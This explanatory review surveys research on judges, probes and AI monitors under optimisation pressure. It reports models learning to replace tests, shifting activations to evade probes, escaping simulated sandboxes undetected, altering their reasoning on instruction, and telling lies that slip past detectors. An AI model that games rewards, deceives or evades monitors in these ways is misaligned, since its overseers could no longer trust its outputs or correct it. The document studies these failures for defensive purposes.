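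The monitors' accuracy on a fixed set of answers didn't predict how well they would hold up when a model was trained against them. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B were almost equally accurate before training, at 85% and 86%, but the trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems with GLM 5.1 as the monitor and only 12.7% with Qwen3-235B. Letting the monitors reason before scoring made Qwen3-235B more accurate at the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

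Training against the probe failed in two stages. At first, the model cheated in ways that the probe had misjudged from the start. Later, the model's activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues measured the shift by scoring each answer twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. The trained model's activations scored an average of 0.24 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe affected training only by reducing the reward, so an ordinary penalty is enough to cause this shift. The shift is worrying because it could also mislead other tools that read activations, without leaving any sign in the text.

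The model's activations shifted even when training prevented cheating. A probe trained on examples of this particular cheat suppressed the cheating, but in new runs the scores still dropped by an average of 0.32. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never started cheating, but its activations still shifted. The probe had been flagging about 60% of the model's honest answers, and the shift removed these false alarms. A shift in activations is therefore not proof that a model is cheating.

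One remedy is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, since training can't change the copy's activations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues did this in *Features as Rewards* (2026) and added constraints to keep the model's text natural. Their model learned the behaviour they wanted instead of evading the probe, though they think further optimisation might lead to evasion. A frozen copy doesn't fix the probe's original errors, so the model could still learn to write text that the probe misjudges.

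### How strong the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues measured the monitor's influence by dividing the penalty by the rest of the reward, averaged over the first 20 training steps. They varied this influence by changing the size of the penalty and how readily the monitor flagged answers. They also compared a fixed penalty with one that grew with the suspicion score, and with *screening*, which removes flagged answers from training without penalising them.

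More influence was correlated with fewer failed runs (−0.65). However, when the monitor was a probe, more influence was also correlated, more weakly, with larger shifts in activations (0.24 in magnitude).

Light penalties failed because cheating still scored higher than honest attempts after the penalty, so the model did not need to evade the monitor. With the penalty at half the reward for a correct program, cheating would earn 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points even if the monitor caught every cheat, while honest attempts would earn about 1.55.

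Heavy penalties caused a different failure, in which the model stopped trying to solve the problems. This happened in 40% of runs with the largest penalty scaled to the suspicion score. Nearly every real attempt carried some penalty, so the model could lose less by submitting something that wasn't an attempt. Overall, 12 of 670 training runs collapsed this way, two of them for a different reason.

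Screening stopped the shift in activations, but the model still learned cheats that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with AI monitors brought no benefit. Even screening with perfect labels failed in four runs out of ten. The labels counted an answer as a cheat only if it replaced the tests and didn't also solve the problem. Answers that did both stayed in the training data, so the model kept learning to replace tests.

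Easier problems also reduced cheating, since honest work earns more reward on them. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest set of problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest.

### Redesigned monitors

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They made the monitors flag more answers and replaced some hard questions with easier ones. They also used a more capable AI monitor and switched the probe from penalties to screening. The table shows the change in the cheating rate compared with training without a monitor.

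| Task and monitor | Original design | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | No reduction | Down 22 percentage points |
| Medical questions, AI monitor | Some reduction | Down 23 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies, AI monitor | No reduction | Down 86 points |

On medical questions, both redesigned monitors brought cheating down to the level seen in training without the loophole. The probe reduced performance by about one percentage point, and the AI monitor didn't reduce it. On biographies, the AI monitor eliminated almost all the cheating, but the answers' average correctness score was 0.32 out of 1, compared with 0.49 without the loophole and 0.11 without a monitor. The probe worked poorly on biographies because it caught only about 30% of the invented ones that emerged during training, although it had caught 68% in the test before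 training.

These designs depend on tolerating many false alarms. In a test before training, the redesigned medical probe flagged 48% of innocent answers. During training, this mostly wastes answers the model could have learned from. The same settings wouldn't work in deployment, because a monitor that blocked nearly half of an agent's innocent actions would make the agent almost useless.

Wong and colleagues also set the redesigned monitors' thresholds using examples from the same tasks, which a developer facing an unknown loophole wouldn't have. They used one small model and loopholes they already understood. Larger models might evade monitors in more sophisticated ways, and loopholes in real training are likely to be more varied.

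### What current models can do

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested much more capable models for AISI. They conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. AISI tested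 a pre-release version of the model without its usual safeguards.

These figures measure what a model can do when asked. AISI didn't keep the least suspicious of several attempts or train the model against the monitor, so the rise from 15% to 45% isn't evidence that selection favours evasion. The rise does mean a search would have more undetected escapes to find. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one undetected escape in five attempts would be 56% at the 15% rate and 95% at the 45% rate.

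Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best model. In OpenAI's tests, as reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These results measure what models can do, and AISI gives no figure for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitors useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning.

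Showing a monitor the model's reasoning usually helps. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions. But Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI test with the opposite result. When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra, it missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of cases or explain why the monitor did worse. The reasoning may have swayed the monitor, as a lone consultant's argument can sway a judge.

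AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, together they would miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same actions.

Weaker monitoring also makes it harder to tell whether models are behaving better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. The drop may well reflect better behaviour, but the number of flags would also halve if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's violations but only 45% of Astra's.

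## Tests of ways to limit the damage

A developer who can't add a critic or redesign the monitor can still rely less on a flawed judge's scores. The simplest way is to draw fewer outputs. In the three-band example, where a small group of mostly wrong programs gets the top scores, ten draws do far better than a thousand. But the developer has to know when to stop, and Huang and colleagues warn that this may be impossible, especially for a single prompt.

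### Sampling with built-in caution

In best-of-n, raising n makes the pool more likely to contain a good answer, but it also makes the top-scoring answer more likely to be one the judge has overrated. Huang and colleagues propose a rule that controls these two effects separately.

The number of draws a search needs depends on *coverage*, meaning how likely the model already is to produce good outputs. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the model with a hypothetical better one. For each output the better model writes, they divide the better model's probability of writing it by the original model's, then average these ratios. A higher average means worse coverage. If a tenth of the original model's programs are correct, and the better model writes only those, in the same relative proportions, the average is 10.

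Let C be this figure and ε² the judge's average squared error on ordinary outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection rule can guarantee a shortfall much below √(C × ε²). If C is 10 and the typical error ε is 0.01, this limit is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constant factors. Best-of-n can only guarantee a shortfall of about 0.1, even with the best choice of n.

Their rule, which they call inference-time pessimism, reaches the lower figure:

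1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the pool is 1. The developer sets β, and a larger β means more caution.
3. Go through a set of outputs one by one. Never accept an output below the cut-off, and accept the others with a probability proportional to how far they are above it.
4. Return the first accepted output, or one more ordinary draw if none is accepted.

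Suppose a model writes only four programs, equally often, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. With β at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.6. The first program is 0.3 above the cut-off and the second is 0.1 above, so the rule picks them 75% and 25% of the time. With β at 0.5, the cut-off falls to 0, and the rule picks the four programs 45%, 35%, 15% and 5% of the time. Best-of-n with many draws would almost always pick the first.

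If scores run from 0 to 1, this rule can make an output at most roughly 1/β times as likely as it is in the model's own sampling, however large N is. With β at 0.1, an exploit that the model writes once in a million attempts would be selected at most about ten times in a million. The developer can therefore increase N without selecting more strongly for high scores. However, the best β depends on the coverage and the judge's error, which developers seldom know.

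Huang and colleagues tested the rule on maths and chemistry questions, drawing about 20,000 answers to each question from small language models. For a fixed β, accuracy rarely fell as N grew. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, compared with a single ordinary answer, for Mistral-7B on school-level maths problems.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic rule, best β |
|---|---|---|
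| OASST (smallest) | −12% | +4% |
| Gemma-RM | +22% | +25% |
| Llama-RM | +58% | +57% |
| ArmoRM (largest) | +64% | +53% |

The pessimistic rule helped with the worst reward model but hurt with the best. The comparison with best-of-n also favours the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but fixed n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n does about as well when n is tuned too. They think this is because every answer in these tests is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in that case. Grading whole proofs might show a difference between the two methods, but they haven't tested this.

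### Picking at random from the top scores

Sriraman and Block read the same experiments as more favourable to best-of-n, which they say mostly did better than the pessimistic rule when well tuned, or did as well with fewer draws. Their own argument for well-tuned best-of-n is based on win rate, which is how often the chosen output beats an ordinary one.

The two analyses differ because the earlier one's worst cases for best-of-n involve rare outputs of very high value. Missing these outputs lowers average quality a lot but barely affects the win rate. Win rate is a natural measure for chatbot answers that people compare in pairs. It is less suitable when some mistakes are far worse than others, because a program that deletes every customer record and one that runs slightly too slowly each count as one loss.

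To prevent judge hacking when the number of sampled outputs, N, is large, Sriraman and Block add a penalty for making outputs much more likely than they were under the original model. The best response to this penalty is to draw N outputs, keep the top N/M by score, and pick one at random. With N at 1,000 and M at 20, the system picks from the 50 highest-scoring outputs. This is a quantilizer applied to the model's own outputs, so their upper bound on the harm from the judge's ranking errors grows with M instead of N.

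In the three-band example, this rule would succeed about 67% of the time with M at 20, however many programs the model writes. With M at 4 it would succeed 80% of the time, which is better than best-of-n achieves at any n. With M at 100, the system picks only from the faulty top band and succeeds 17% of the time. The developer therefore has to choose M instead of n. Sriraman and Block acknowledge this and expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

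Both rules give up much of the benefit of search when correct answers are rare. Suppose one program in a thousand is correct and the judge always ranks correct programs first. The top-ranked of 1,000 programs is then correct 63% of the time, while a random pick from the top 5% is correct only 2% of the time. A long search helps most on hard problems, so capping it there is hard to justify unless the judge is known to be unreliable.

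### Checking part of an answer

A developer can also gather evidence that the judge's score doesn't contain. The programmer with twenty database programs may not be able to fully verify any of them, but can check whether the two databases ever give different customers the same number. If they do, every program that assumes they don't is wrong, so one check can rule out several candidates.

*Best-of-Evidence* turns this into a procedure. It lists the claims on which candidates disagree and records whether each candidate asserts a claim, denies it or does neither. Starting from a majority vote, it estimates how much each available check could improve the final choice relative to the resources the check uses. It runs the most promising check, updates the candidates' scores, and repeats until the budget runs out or no remaining check seems worth the resources. A claim that all the leading candidates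 share is not worth checking, because the result would change all their scores in the same way.

In an ideal case, 64 candidates represent every combination of six yes-or-no claims, and checking each claim once identifies the right candidate in six checks. Testing whole candidates one at a time takes 60 checks to find it with more than 95% probability.

The gains were much smaller on real questions about medical images. One model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a larger one did most of the checks. On four sets of questions, accuracy was 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points higher than with a majority vote, and the gain on two of them could be chance. Choosing checks carefully was clearly better than choosing them at random on only one set, where the random method also had fewer kinds of check available.

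The method assumes that parts of an answer are easier to check than the whole, but this wasn't true of the larger model. Its verdicts on individual claims scored 0.50 to 0.54 at separating right candidates from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, while its verdicts on whole answers scored 0.61 to 0.72. On the hardest set, even perfect checks couldn't have fixed 706 of the 1,333 questions that the majority vote got wrong, because the pool contained no correct answer to them. The experiment always used 16 candidates, so it doesn't show whether extra evidence would stop accuracy from falling as that number grows.

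A judge can also gather evidence with fewer resources by attempting the task itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges from the Qwen3 family committed to their own solution before assessing the candidates. This helped every judge that could solve the task and hurt the smallest one, which couldn't. The method is therefore least promising when the judge is much weaker than the model it assesses, which is when scalable oversight most needs it.

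### Keeping a lie detector out of the reward

When a monitor's score is part of the training reward, the model can learn to evade the monitor. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, have tested a less direct approach, in which a lie detector helps label the training data and is not used afterwards.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) introduced the method in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They trained a detector on a model's activations, using a small set of answers already labelled truthful or deceptive, and then ran it on a much larger set. An expensive, reliable labeller assessed the answers it flagged, and a cheap labeller, easily fooled by plausible lies, assessed the rest. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained the language model against it.

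The experiments simulated both labellers. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the formula that turned points into preferences, an undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12%. The truth wins about 87% of all comparisons if the detector catches 99% of lies, and about 64% if it catches only 60%. A reward model that can't tell detected lies from undetected ones should therefore favour honesty.

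The reward model may learn which lies escape detection, and the language model may then learn to tell them. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the incentive to lie undetected remains. In the worst conditions they tested, reinforcement learning produced models that deceived in more than 85% of answers. It produced honest models instead when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Training on a fixed set of answers, which gives a model less chance to discover new kinds of lie, kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors.

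*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. In a typical example, the model's instructions mention an embarrassing fact, such as a leak of personal data, and a user asks a question that can't be answered honestly without mentioning it. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest.

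The trend was clear only with detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and few of the runs used the largest model. The trend also doesn't show that larger models are less able to exploit the method, because with the weaker detectors, larger reward models were better at favouring undetected lies over honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the larger language models offset this by lying less before reinforcement learning began.

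Hollinsworth and colleagues found little sign of the shift in activations that other researchers saw when they penalised a model directly with a probe. Retraining the detector on the trained models' activations left the rate of undetected lies about the same. But Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test the direct penalty for comparison, and they kept every model close to its starting point, so the experiment can't show how much of the protection came from keeping the detector out of the reward.

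The main practical problem was false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that a detector trained on the same kind of data as the task, and set to catch 90% of lies, flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Detectors trained on other data flagged 4% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Each false alarm sends an honest answer to the expensive labeller, which at those rates removes most of the saving.

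A cheaper version rejects every flagged answer. It led to about as much undetected deception as the full method, between 10% and 20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend it when false alarms are rare, although it still worked in a test where the detector flagged up to about half of the honest answers.

Even in the best of these results, about one answer in seven was still an undetected lie, which would be poor for a model that people need to trust. The lies were also unusually easy to check because they contradicted something in the conversation, so a monitor that read the text could have caught them. Lies about facts that appear nowhere in the conversation would be a harder and probably more realistic test.

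### Testing an overseer under selection

Each of these remedies has a setting that a developer must choose, and the right choice depends on how the overseer performs as search increases. Tests on a fixed set of answers are a reasonable place to start. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on such a test and their performance at best-of-n selection on other tasks. Such tests help a developer choose between judges, but not decide how far to search with the chosen one, because a fault confined to the very highest scores has little effect on the test average.

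A better test copies the planned use. A programmer who intends to pick from 20 programs could take tasks with known results, have the model write a hundred programs for each, and calculate how often the highest-scoring of n programs succeeds, for every n up to 20 and somewhat beyond. If the winners' scores keep rising after the success rate levels off, that would be an early warning of judge hacking. The programmer should choose n on one set of tasks and measure success on another, since the n that does best on a small set may do so by chance.

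The candidates in the test should also come from the model that will write the real ones. In a pilot by Landesberg, a judge chose among several answers from one model for each of 24 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.70 with the reference scores overall, but its choices achieved only 2% of the possible improvement over a random pick. The pilot is too small to give a reliable figure. In Landesberg's larger test, a judge would have needed a correlation of about 0.4 among answers to the same prompt to achieve half of the possible improvement when choosing from four candidates.

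A test result may not hold after even a small edit to the judge's prompt. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* changed one word in its judges' instructions and had the judges reassess the same 1,920 programs, with unit tests as ground truth. The Llama and Mistral judges went from rejecting too many of the selected programs to greatly overrating them.

When no answer key exists, developers often check the winners with a held-out judge, one that played no part in selecting them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) did this for answers chosen from between 4 and 40 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the average gain over a single answer, as scored by the held-out judge, rose from 7.8 points to 17.2. This is good evidence that the search was not just exploiting one judge's peculiarities. But the held-out judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was a larger model from the same family as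 one of the two judges that made the selections, and answers that benefited from a mistake both judges made would have counted as improvements.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives 0.9 to a program that catches errors and ignores them, the scores look exactly as they would if the program deserved 0.9. Disagreement between judges reveals errors they don't share, but judges who agree may all be wrong in the same way.

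Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. If J judges have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, eight judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. A stronger held-out judge doesn't solve this, because its own errors look the same in the data as errors shared by all the others. Afrin and Shihab recommend checking against two sources that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge.

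If no exact verifier exists, people have to audit a sample of the winners, because a random sample of all outputs would mostly contain ordinary ones, which the judge scores most reliably. The audit can be fairly small if the developer only needs to rule out a large problem. If 100 randomly chosen winners are all sound, the true share of bad winners is probably below 3%. People also make systematic errors, so auditors need enough time and tools to check more than whether an output looks right. After training, the developer needs a new sample, because the model may have learned to write kinds of outputs that were not in the first sample.

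Random audits are much less useful for monitors. If one in 10,000 actions that a monitor passes is harmful, a sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including one. A tester must instead write harmful plans, or have a model write them, and give the monitor as many versions as a real agent could try. The tester then examines the version with the lowest suspicion score and checks whether the monitor would have let it through.
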